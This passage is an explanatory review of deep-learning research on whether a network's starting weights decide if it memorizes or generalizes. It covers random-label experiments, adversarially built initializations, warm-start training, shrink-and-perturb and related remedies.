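# Does the starting point of training decide whether a neural network memorizes or generalizes?

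## What memorizing, generalizing and starting point mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples. Many networks have more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights can reproduce those examples perfectly. Some of these settings also give good answers on new examples, while others do no better than guessing. Researchers disagree about what determines which kind of setting training reaches. One possibility is that it depends on the starting point, meaning the values of the weights before training.

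Generalizing and memorizing solutions are both settings that fit the training examples, so we can't tell them apart from those examples alone. A generalizing solution also does well on new examples from the same source, while a memorizing solution does poorly on them.

### How training works

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, use the task of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Each training example pairs the detector readings with the right label. The network turns the readings into a number, a loss function measures how far that number lies from the label, and the average over all the examples is the training loss. Gradient descent lowers this loss step by step. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight rises, and each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

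new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the training loss)

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over every example is slow, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch. The batch size is the number of examples in the mini-batch. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the noise in this estimate is multiplied by the learning rate at each step, so a high rate can throw the weights out of a shallow dip in the loss where a low rate would leave them. Adam, the other optimizer discussed here, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to give every weight its own step size.

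Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right. Test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training.

### The random-label experiment

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result, without retuning anything. Nothing in a photograph now predicted its label, but the networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

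| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

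Guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The network, its size, the optimizer and the near-perfect fit are the same in both halves of the table. Only the labels differ. So a perfect fit cannot by itself explain why the networks do well on real photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that SGD cannot be reaching only a small and simple subset of what a network can represent, because it could not then have fitted the random labels.

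Random labels allow no generalizing solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether memorizing solutions exist when the labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n inputs of d numbers each. The training and test photographs total 60,000, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, so some setting of about 122,000 weights in such a network gets every training photograph right and gives random answers on the test photographs. Ordinary training seems to avoid such memorizing solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) note in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that networks trained by SGD from independent random starts tend to generalize about equally well.

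The traditional safeguard against memorizing is explicit regularization, which means anything added to training to favour simpler fits. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or brightened photographs, that keep the original label. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without these methods. With true labels, the small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with both and 85.75% with neither, so most of its success did not come from them. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorizing, since Inception and the plain networks still fitted random labels with it on, although AlexNet did not. Many researchers therefore turned to implicit regularization, the optimizer's tendency to reach some fits rather than others without an added penalty.

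Some papers use "memorization" in a slightly different sense. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, apply it to networks trained on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. They trained several kinds of network, including ResNet-18. When only some of the labels were wrong, test accuracy rose early in training, then fell as the network began fitting the wrong labels too. Yet a simple classifier applied to the network's hidden layers was often more accurate on new examples than the network's own output. A network can therefore count as memorizing because of its outputs while its hidden layers still carry useful features.

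### The set of perfect fits

A model with two weights can show why the starting point might matter. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example perfectly, so the perfect fits form a line. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on this line, but for the new input (1, 0), the first pair outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

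Gradient descent on this example changes both weights by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays the same. Training that starts at (3, 2) ends at (1, 0), training that starts at (2, 3) ends at (0, 1), and training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). Training stops wherever it reaches the line, because the loss there is zero and its slope is zero in every direction.

Large networks have the same geometry with many more dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that with n weights and d training examples, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly, if any exist, form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Under a mild further condition, the loss curves upwards in d directions at each point of the surface and is flat, to second order, in the other n − d. If a network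 has several outputs, each output of each example counts separately towards d. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, and 50,000 photographs with ten outputs each impose 500,000 conditions, which would leave more than a million flat directions. This count is rough because the proof assumes smooth activation functions, and Inception's have a corner.

This surface is the zero-loss set. Every point on it has the same training loss, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them. Mini-batches don't change that, because when the network fits every example exactly, the gradient from any mini-batch is also zero.

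Other forces can still move the weights along the set. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) studies training in which some noise persists, for instance because fresh random errors keep entering the labels. The weights then jitter around the set. Nothing pushes them back when they move along it, so tiny biases in the jitter add up to a slow drift, with a speed proportional to the square of the learning rate. With label noise, the weights drift towards places where the loss curves less sharply. In classification, a weak gradient remains even without noise, because the usual loss never quite reaches zero with finite weights.

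Weight decay is the most direct of these forces, because it keeps changing the weights after the loss has stopped falling. In the two-weight model it shrinks the difference between the weights to zero, so every start ends near (½, ½). Whether this helps the model generalize depends on the rule behind the data. If the rule is to average the two inputs, weight decay brings every start close to the right answer. If the rule is to return the first input, weight decay prevents the start at (3, 2) from reaching the right answer, which it would otherwise have done. Removing the influence of the start is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalizing.

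Zhang and colleagues show that a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) doesn't always mean better generalization. In linear models, SGD that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. When they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits differently, the norm of this solution rose from about 220 to 390, but its test error halved.

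### Three ways a start can vary

The starting point, or initialization, is the set of values the weights have when a stage of training begins. A new network's weights start as random numbers, because weights that started equal would receive identical updates and stay equal. Starting points can differ in three ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The random seed is the number that sets the random draw of starting weights. Changing it gives different individual weights with the same overall statistics. In much software the seed also sets the order of the training examples, so runs with different seeds often differ in both starting weights and example order.

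The initial weight size is the scale of the random distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Common rules set it according to the number of inputs each layer receives, so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through the network. Researchers can vary it separately from the seed. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tried scales from 0.1 to 2.5 with ten seeds at each. They concluded that how strongly the finished model reflects its initial weight size depends on the whole training procedure.

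Finally, the starting weights may already encode something from earlier training. In fine-tuning, for example, a developer takes a trained network and continues training it on a new task. An artificial case is the random-label start, in which the network first fits its training inputs with random labels and then trains on the true ones. Liu and colleagues found that plain SGD from such a start ends at poor solutions, even though ordinary seeds lead to good ones. So even if a hundred ordinary seeds give similar results, we can infer little about a start like this.

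A network that memorizes its training data may still generalize later. In grokking, a network fits its training data, but its test accuracy stays poor for a long stretch of further training and then climbs. Path dependence is the sensitivity of a finished model's behaviour to the details of its training run, including the starting point, the order of the examples and what the network happened to learn first. A training process can be insensitive to its seed and still be path dependent in other ways.

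### Four candidate answers

What, then, settles which kind of fit a network reaches? Four answers compete.

- The start decides: the first weights fix which part of the zero-loss set lies within reach, and training stops there.
- The training recipe decides: the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, regularization and length of training lead to the same kind of fit from almost any start.
- The architecture decides: the way a network is built favours generalizing fits before training begins, perhaps because they fill far more of weight space than memorizing ones (the volume hypothesis).
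- The data decide: real photographs and texts contain regularities that a simple fit can use, and random labels contain none.

These can be true together, and the two-weight model already mixes several of them. In at least one case, neither a starting point nor the usual kind of training recipe is involved. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduced the noisy-label results on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that computes its predictions by linear algebra and has no initial weights. It fitted noisy labels perfectly and still generalized reasonably well. Wilson concludes that a very flexible model with a mild built-in preference for simple solutions is all one needs. The result is good evidence that a model can fit noisy labels and still generalize without a starting point, but it doesn't show that the starting point has no effect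 in networks that have one.

Wilson backs the argument with a long-standing bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here n is the number of examples, Δ is the range of the loss, and P(h) is the weight that a scheme fixed in advance gives to the fitted model h. If the scheme favours models with short descriptions, a network that compresses well gets a strong guarantee, however many parameters it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the guarantee is tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen scheme, which is an assumption about the data. They argue that anyone who appeals to built-in simplicity must still explain why simple fits should suit real datasets. They sketch one possible explanation without endorsing it, which is that the way people collect and classify data leaves simple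 patterns in it.

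## Experiments that start from memorized random labels

If the starting point decides whether a network memorizes or generalizes, changing only the starting weights should be enough to make it generalize poorly. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting from weights the network had learned by training on random labels.

### How to build a bad start

Liu and colleagues call the result an adversarial initialization. Building it takes the training images but not their true labels:

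1. Make R copies of every training image.
2. In each copy, set a random N% of the pixels to zero.
3. Give each copy its own random label, so that copies of the same photograph usually carry different labels.
4. Train a randomly initialized network on all the copies with plain SGD until it gets every one right, and keep its weights.

The copies make this harder than fitting one random label per photograph, because the network has to tell near-identical images apart. They also make the resulting network a worse starting point. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels zeroed, the final test accuracy of plain SGD fell as R grew, quickly at first and then more slowly.

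Liu and colleagues illustrated the damage with a toy example. They drew 50 points from each of two well-separated clouds in the plane and trained a small network to tell the clouds apart. From a random start, SGD put the boundary almost as far as possible from both clouds. A network that had fitted random labels had an extremely tangled boundary, with some points right beside it. After training on the true labels, this network classified every point correctly, but its boundary was still needlessly complicated. Adding data augmentation and weight decay to this training recovered the simple boundary.

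The main experiments used four image networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 with 90,000 training images, and a reduced ImageNet with about 123,000). Liu and colleagues ran each setup five times with different seeds and compared two ways of training on the true labels. The first was plain SGD, and the second, the full recipe, added random crops and flips, weight decay, and momentum, which adds 0.9 of the previous step to each new one.

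### What the bad start did

Plain SGD fitted the true labels almost perfectly from either start, and about equally fast. But the random-label start led to much lower test accuracy, by up to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, though DenseNet40 lost less than the other networks. With the full recipe, test accuracy was nearly the same from both starts.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of the three additions. Training accuracy rounds to 100% in all of them, so the table gives only test accuracy.

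| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The starting weights alone account for a loss of 29 points in the top row but make no difference in the bottom row. So whether the starting point decides the outcome depends on the training recipe.

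With augmentation or weight decay alone, networks from the bad start finish about four points below those from a random start. Weight decay was also erratic, with a spread of 3.7 points between runs from the bad start. With momentum alone, the gap is only 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that each addition by itself largely overcomes the bad start without quite reaching the accuracy of a random start, but this fits augmentation and weight decay better than momentum. Momentum changes how the optimizer moves and doesn't penalize complicated fits, so the table is weaker evidence for regularization in particular than the paper suggests.

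Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues reproduced the main result in an entry to the 2021 Reproducibility Challenge. They rewrote the experiment in a different software library and ran ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. They tested only plain SGD and the full recipe, and their accuracy curves closely followed the originals.

Coelho and colleagues could not match some of the supporting measurements. Liu and colleagues had reported that plain SGD ended with larger weights from the bad start, and took this as a sign of a more complicated model. The reproduction found a similar trend, but with weight norms around 10⁵, while the original plots had values around 10⁵⁰. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 10³⁸. Related measures, which multiply weights along paths through the network, did not match either. Coelho and colleagues also noticed that the original code zeroes only one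 colour channel of each chosen pixel, so the altered images have coloured specks instead of black ones. They kept this behaviour in their reproduction. One referee of the paper by Liu and colleagues had asked whether the zeroing was necessary, and the reproduction doesn't settle that.

Another referee pointed out that Liao and colleagues had already trained networks on random labels and then on true ones, and found that the final test accuracy varied with the share of random labels. Test accuracy can also fall without a separate memorizing stage. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl and colleagues (2020) began training on CIFAR-10 with every label wrong. They corrected a fixed number of labels after each pass through the data, until all were right after 1,000 passes. Final training accuracy hardly changed, but test accuracy levelled off well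 below normal and stayed there during further training on the correct labels.

### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights travelled from the start of true-label training to its end. They divided the distance by the size of the final weights:

d(start, end) = ‖start − end‖ / ‖end‖

From the random-label start on CIFAR-10, the averages over five runs were:

| Network | Plain SGD | Full recipe |
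| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet40 | 0.35 | 28.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.21 | 12.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.19 | 36.3 |
| VGG16 | 0.26 | 26.8 |

Plain SGD moved much less when it started from memorized labels than from an ordinary random start, where it travelled 0.8 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that SGD changes the memorizing network just enough to fit the new labels. This is consistent with the geometry of the zero-loss set if some weights that fit the new labels perfectly lie close to the memorizing weights.

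The figures for the full recipe exaggerate the contrast with plain SGD, because the formula divides by the size of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. A distance of 12.4 is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones. Dividing by the size of the starting weights instead gives ResNet18 a distance of about 1 under the full recipe and about 0.2 under plain SGD. By this measure, the full recipe moved the weights roughly five times as far, rather than sixty, and much of that movement was shrinkage.

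### What lets a network leave

One referee of Liu and colleagues objected that the learning rate might explain the escape from a bad start, since large steps after the random-label stage could scramble the memorized weights. Liu and colleagues accept that a few steps at an enormous learning rate might force plain SGD out of a bad start. To avoid this, they used standard schedules, beginning at 0.1 on CIFAR, and plain SGD did not escape at that rate. But momentum of 0.9 can make steps up to ten times longer when they keep pointing the same way, so the success of momentum fits the referee's explanation. A run of plain SGD at ten times the learning rate would have helped to separate the effect of momentum from that of step size, but the table doesn't include one.

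These different additions could all work because each keeps the weights moving for longer, which gives training more opportunity to leave the bad region. Plain SGD stops once it fits every example, but augmentation keeps supplying altered images that the network may get wrong, weight decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero, and long steps overshoot.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested whether label noise can move a network away from a solution that generalizes poorly. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels and then with the true ones, which left it with perfect training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. They then continued training without augmentation or weight decay, flipping each label with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to within 1% of what ordinary SGD reaches from a random initialization.

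The movement has a useful direction because label noise pushes the weights towards flatter places. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it acts like a penalty on sharp curvature with strength

λ = ησ² / B

where η is the learning rate, σ² the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. Longer steps and smaller batches both strengthen it. In the experiment, test accuracy rose as the curvature fell. Label noise counts as explicit regularization in the broad sense, but it puts no direct penalty on large weights and gives the network no extra information about the images.

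Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also moves the weights towards flatter regions of the loss. Before each step, it shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It measures the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, started from the 48% solution that Damian and colleagues had released. Gradient descent left test accuracy at 48%, while SAM kept improving it. Training accuracy remained at 100% under SAM, so the weights were moving along the zero-loss set towards solutions that generalize better.

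*Monge SAM* (2025) compares different trial distances from a start that also had 48% test accuracy. The learning rate was only 0.001, to keep the weights near the bad solution. With a trial distance of 0.03, SAM ended about 6% above SGD after 500 passes through the data. With 0.05, it quickly left the region and found much better solutions. A more cautious variant of SAM also improved, but stayed in the original region. So a network can escape a bad solution either by moving gradually through connected solutions that fit the training data perfectly or by jumping to another region.

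These experiments are good evidence that the effects of a memorizing start need not be permanent. They are weaker evidence that the remedy works in other settings, because the reproduction and the tests of label noise and SAM all used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Regularization also did not close the gap in warm-start experiments, where the network first trains on part of the real data.

### When random labels help

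Other researchers have found that training on random labels can help later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images. In one setup, the network learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. Larger weights alone can speed up later training, so Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their original size between the stages, and the benefit remained.

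Maennel and colleagues begin their explanation with the early layers. Small patches of a photograph vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Statisticians call these directions principal components. The researchers proved that, for inputs from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal components as the data, on average. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels favour any direction, so only the spread of the inputs can shape the weights. Measurements on real photographs showed nearly the same alignment.

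The proof doesn't determine how much the weights should vary in each direction. In experiments, as the data's variation in a direction increased, the weights' variation in that direction first rose and then fell. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the network learns faster in directions where the data varies more, but that training limits the directions with the most variation so they don't dominate the others.

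They then tested whether alignment alone could explain the benefit. In a small network, they skipped the random-label stage and drew new first-layer weights with the same statistics as the pretrained ones, which recovered almost all of the speed-up. Next they set three layers directly from the statistics of the images. After 1,000 training steps, training accuracy was 68%, compared with 58% from an ordinary start, and test accuracy was 56%, compared with 53%. The benefit therefore has little to do with the memorized labels.

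When Maennel and colleagues changed the initial weight size and the number of random classes, pretraining slowed later learning instead of speeding it up. The harm comes mainly from the later layers. In that setup, many units in those layers stopped responding as soon as the second task began, and some never recovered. These units output zero unless their input is positive, and a unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient and can't learn. Making the network wider reduced the harm because more working units were left. Over a large set of experiments, however, pretraining often sped up later training and rarely slowed it.

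This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' results than it first seems, because a starting point can speed up training and still lead to a worse solution. Maennel and colleagues mainly measured training speed, while Liu and colleagues measured final accuracy on new images. In the VGG16 examples, final test accuracy on true labels was lower after random-label pretraining even when training was faster, though Maennel and colleagues did not investigate why.

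The designs also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues used the same photographs in both stages, so the network could reuse whatever it had learned for identifying each one. Maennel and colleagues switched to new photographs and rescaled the weights. Either change might reduce the damage, but neither team tested either change on its own.

To address this conflict, Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023) studied when a random-label start leads to poor generalization in *Learning from Setbacks*. They used simplified models to examine several possible explanations, including the quality of the network's internal features and complex structure in the data.

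The useful features in the hidden layers of networks trained on partly wrong labels can also improve the networks' own answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple classifier from the last hidden layer's responses to the mislabelled training data, then copied it into the network's final weights. In many cases this improved test accuracy without further training. However, those networks had some correct labels to learn from, unlike networks trained on random labels. Some of the useful information may not come from training, because a related classifier did better than chance on the hidden layers of untrained networks.

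Something besides alignment must also carry over between randomly labelled examples. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) counted how many passes through the data a network needed to fit 95% of its labels. With n training images, the number was close to a + b/n. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, which gives nearly 60 passes for 3,125 images but about 36 for 50,000. The network needed to see each image fewer times when there were more unrelated images to memorize. The same happened when they replaced the photographs with random pixels, which have no preferred directions for the weights to align with. They leave the cause open.

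*Target noise* (2026) proposes fitting a network to random noise before training it on its real target, as a low-compute way to initialize it for high-resolution learning.

### Whether ordinary starts lie near bad ones

The experiments by Liu and colleagues show that bad solutions exist for correctly labelled photographs, and that anyone can construct a starting point from which plain SGD reaches them. The distances they measured don't support their stronger suggestion that bad models always lie close to random starts and are easy to find from almost anywhere. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the distance from a random start was 0.87 to the memorizing weights and 0.95 to an ordinary good solution. Both distances are nearly as large as the weights themselves, so neither solution is especially close to the start.

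More importantly, training found the memorizing weights only because the labels were random. With true labels, plain SGD from five random starts reached 84.8% test accuracy, with a spread of 0.2 points. We can't learn from this design how often a random draw would produce a bad start. Measuring the volume of weight space around deliberately poisoned networks addresses that question more directly.

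The random seed strongly affects how a network classifies new images when the training labels are random, but much less when they are true. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, and their predictions for each image were spread evenly over the classes. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on new images.

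This dependence on the seed can persist through later training when networks are first trained on noisy labels. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024), networks trained only on correct labels learned similar decision boundaries from different seeds on a synthetic four-dimensional task. Networks pretrained on noisy labels learned boundaries that varied with the seed and relied more on features that are harder to learn.

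## Experiments that start from a model trained on other data

In practice, nobody would choose to start from a model trained on random labels, but warm starts are common. An organization that keeps collecting data has to update its models, and continuing from the last model's weights takes less compute than starting again from random ones. Because the labels are correct throughout, one might expect the earlier training to improve the final accuracy, or at worst not to affect it.

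### Half the data first

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained a ResNet18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and then on all of them. They compared this warm-started network with a ResNet18 trained on all the photographs from random weights. The warm-started network converged faster and reached a similar training loss, but it did worse on new photographs.

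| Optimizer | Accuracy on new photographs, fresh start | Accuracy on new photographs, warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |

By the end, both networks had seen every training photograph with its true label. The network that saw half of them first scored 4.5 points lower with SGD and 3.6 points lower with Adam.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values and has no hidden layers, lost almost nothing from a warm start. Its loss has a single minimum, so training moves toward the same solution from any start. A ResNet18 has a vast set of zero-loss solutions, and training can end at almost any of them. We would expect this difference if the start does its damage by affecting which perfect fit training reaches. The damage isn't limited to photographs, because Ash and Adams also trained a recurrent network on film reviews that arrived 500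 at a time, and the warm-started version again did worse.

Ash and Adams rejected the obvious explanation that the network overfits the first half of the data. When they cut the first stage short, even a few passes through that half lowered the final accuracy. Adding penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting helped, but a fresh network with the same penalties still did better.

### Warm starts that generalize well

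Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks generalized as well as fresh ones, but they took just as long to train.

Ash and Adams computed the correlation between the networks' starting weights and their final weights. A correlation of 1 means that the final weights follow the same pattern as the starting weights, apart from their scale, and 0 means that no such pattern remains. In the warm-started networks that generalized well, the final weights had little correlation with the starting weights. Other measures of similarity, including distance, gave similar results.

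The learning rate and batch size affect which solutions a network reaches even from a random start. The same settings could therefore erase the old weights and separately improve the final solution, so it doesn't follow that a warm start is harmless only once training has erased it. A cleaner test would change only the starting weights.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed such a change, which they called shrink and perturb. Before training on the enlarged dataset, they replaced every weight according to the rule

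new weight = λ × old weight + noise

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is a small random number. With λ = 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start. With λ = 0, only the noise remains, and the network starts afresh. In between, the network keeps some of what it has learned.

They attribute the benefit of shrinking to more balanced gradients. A warm-started network already fits the old examples, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the first updates depend mostly on the new examples. Suppose a network has three layers, no constant terms, and units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying every weight by 0.4 multiplies its output by 0.4³ = 0.064. The highest-scoring class stays the highest, so the predictions do not change, but the network becomes much less confident in them, and the old examples contribute to the gradient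 again.

Suppose a network in a two-class task gives an old example a score of 6 in favour of the right class, and a new example a score of 2 in favour of the wrong class. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to each score is equal in size to the probability the network gives to the wrong class, which is 0.0025 for the old example and 0.88 for the new one, about 350 times as much. Shrinking changes these values to 0.41 and 0.53. Both examples now contribute substantially to the next update, although the network still classifies them as before.

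With shrink and perturb, networks that kept training as their datasets grew matched networks trained from scratch, and sometimes outperformed them. Ash and Adams also tried the method on networks first trained on a different dataset. When the new dataset was large, ordinary pretraining often did worse than a random start, while shrink and perturb did at least as well as both.

That a warm-started network can overtake a fresh one suggests that the method does more than repair a bad start. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, tested this by applying it to networks that had nothing to recover from. They trained more than 15,000 models on image datasets that stayed the same throughout. Some trained without interruption. Others trained in stages, with λ = 0.4 and a fresh random draw scaled by 0.1 at each break, for the same total number of steps. For ResNet18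 on CIFAR-10, the test accuracies were:

| Added to training | No interruption | Shrink and perturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Augmentation | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Augmentation and a falling learning rate | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| Augmentation, a falling learning rate and weight decay | 95.0% | 94.7% |

In the top row, shrink and perturb adds five points to a network that started from random weights and saw all its data from the beginning. It therefore also works as a general regularizer, which makes its success with warm starts weaker evidence about what is wrong with them. With the full set of ordinary methods, the gain disappears. But Zaidi and colleagues found that re-initialization still helped substantially when some of the training labels were wrong. Wrong labels give a network more to memorize, and an occasional partial reset may help by undoing some of that memorization.

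### Why regularization closed one gap and not the other

Ash and Adams found that regularization penalties did not fix the poor generalization of warm-started networks, yet the full training recipe of Liu and colleagues removed the harm caused by first memorizing random labels. It seems odd that the harm from training on correct labels would be harder to undo, but the training recipes differed in several ways, which probably explains most of the conflict.

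The learning rate is one difference. Ash and Adams used 0.001 in their basic comparison, while Liu and colleagues began at 0.1. Accuracy also suggests that Ash and Adams's basic recipe was weak. Their fresh ResNet18 reached 56.2% with SGD, while Liu and colleagues got 84.8% from the same architecture with no regularization. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. In reply to a referee, Ash and Adams trained with a standard schedule for 350 passes, starting from 100 photographs and adding 10,000 at a time, and the warm-started network still fell behind.

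The effect of a weight penalty depends on the learning rate, because each step of plain SGD shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the penalty coefficient. With a common coefficient of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone would shrink the starting weights to about a third of their size in 20,000 steps, or about 50 passes through CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same shrinkage would take about 5,000 passes, so a penalty that seems ineffective may just need more training time.

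Augmentation seems to matter most. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, criticizes earlier studies for often leaving it out. The paper reports no loss of generalization from warm starts under standard training with augmentation, whether the network begins from random weights, is a pretrained model being fine-tuned, or is a foundation model (a large model meant for many uses).

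Ordinary good practice may not remove quite all the damage from a warm start. Shin and colleagues (2024), in *DASH*, combined augmentation, weight decay and a learning rate of 0.1, which is close to the recipe of Liu and colleagues. Warm starts reached 94.35% on CIFAR-10, against 94.73% for fresh starts, and 74.10% on CIFAR-100, against 75.98%. The CIFAR-10 gap hardly matters, but the CIFAR-100 gap is nearly two points. Still, ordinary good practice removed most of the damage in both papers.

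The data used for pretraining may matter too. According to Shin and colleagues, Igl and colleagues found that pretraining on random labels did less harm than pretraining on a small part of the correctly labelled data. One possible reason is that the true labels contradict nearly everything a network has memorized from random ones, so it has to change. A network that has memorized a small correctly labelled dataset already gets those examples right, so the loss doesn't push it to fit them in a way that generalizes better.

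### What the network learns from too little data

Shin and colleagues developed a similar idea into a theory of warm starts. In their account, a network first learns features that many examples share, such as the shape of a wing. It then fits the remaining examples by memorizing details peculiar to each one, which they treat as noise. Once the network has memorized an example, that example produces almost no gradient, so it no longer helps the network learn shared features.

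A made-up example shows why the order of the data would then matter. Suppose a network learns a feature only if at least ten examples it has not yet fitted share it, and eight examples in each half of the data have it. A fresh network trains on all sixteen at once and learns the feature. A warm-started network trains on the first eight alone, which are too few, so it memorizes them. When the second half is added, only eight unfitted examples have the feature, so the network memorizes those too and never learns the feature.

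If memorizing in the first stage causes the harm, stopping that stage before memorizing begins should prevent it. Shin and colleagues found that warm starts began to hurt only after first-stage accuracy had passed about 50%. This is hard to reconcile with Ash and Adams, who found damage after a few passes and concluded that overfitting was not to blame. Both results could hold if a few passes are enough to exceed that accuracy, which depends on the network and the learning rate. The gap that remains under strong penalties is a more serious objection to the theory, unless those penalties prevented only some of the memorizing.

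The theory also suggests a more selective remedy than shrinking every weight equally. Shin and colleagues compare the direction of each unit's weights with the direction that would reduce the loss on the data. They shrink the weights less when the two directions align, to try to keep shared features and discard memorized noise. The method improved test accuracy and training speed on image tasks.

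Lee, Cho and colleagues (*Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, 2024) varied the first stage more systematically. They used four pairs of datasets and networks, from a small network on handwritten digits to VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The first stage used between 10% and 100% of the training images, with up to half the labels replaced by random ones. The second stage always used the full dataset with correct labels. Final test accuracy fell as the first dataset got smaller and as its labels got noisier, and was lowest when the first dataset was both small and noisy.

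Every network received about the same number of updates in the first stage, so the length of that stage alone cannot explain the trend. The networks differed in how many images they were trained on and how often each image was repeated. A network given a tenth of the images went through them 1,000 times instead of 100. This fits the memorization account well, but the experiment does not separate the effect of less variety from that of more repetition.

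All these networks fitted the second dataset almost perfectly. Loss of plasticity means that a trained network becomes worse at learning from new data, and Lee and colleagues argue that the term covers two different problems: losing the ability to fit new data and losing the ability to generalize from it. In the hardest case, with 10% of the images and half the labels wrong, they tried several remedies designed for the first problem, such as reviving units that had stopped responding. The networks fitted the data faster but did no better on new images.

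Weight decay and augmentation helped. Augmentation brought the warm-started networks to about the level of fresh networks trained without it, but fresh networks trained with it did better. If only the warm-started network gets a remedy, the gap can therefore seem to close even though it would remain if both networks got it. Shrinking was the most effective single method. Lee and colleagues used a version without new noise, which set each weight to 80% of its original random value plus 20% of its current value. Combining shrinking with weight decay and augmentation brought the networks close to the performance of fresh ones.

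### Repeated retraining

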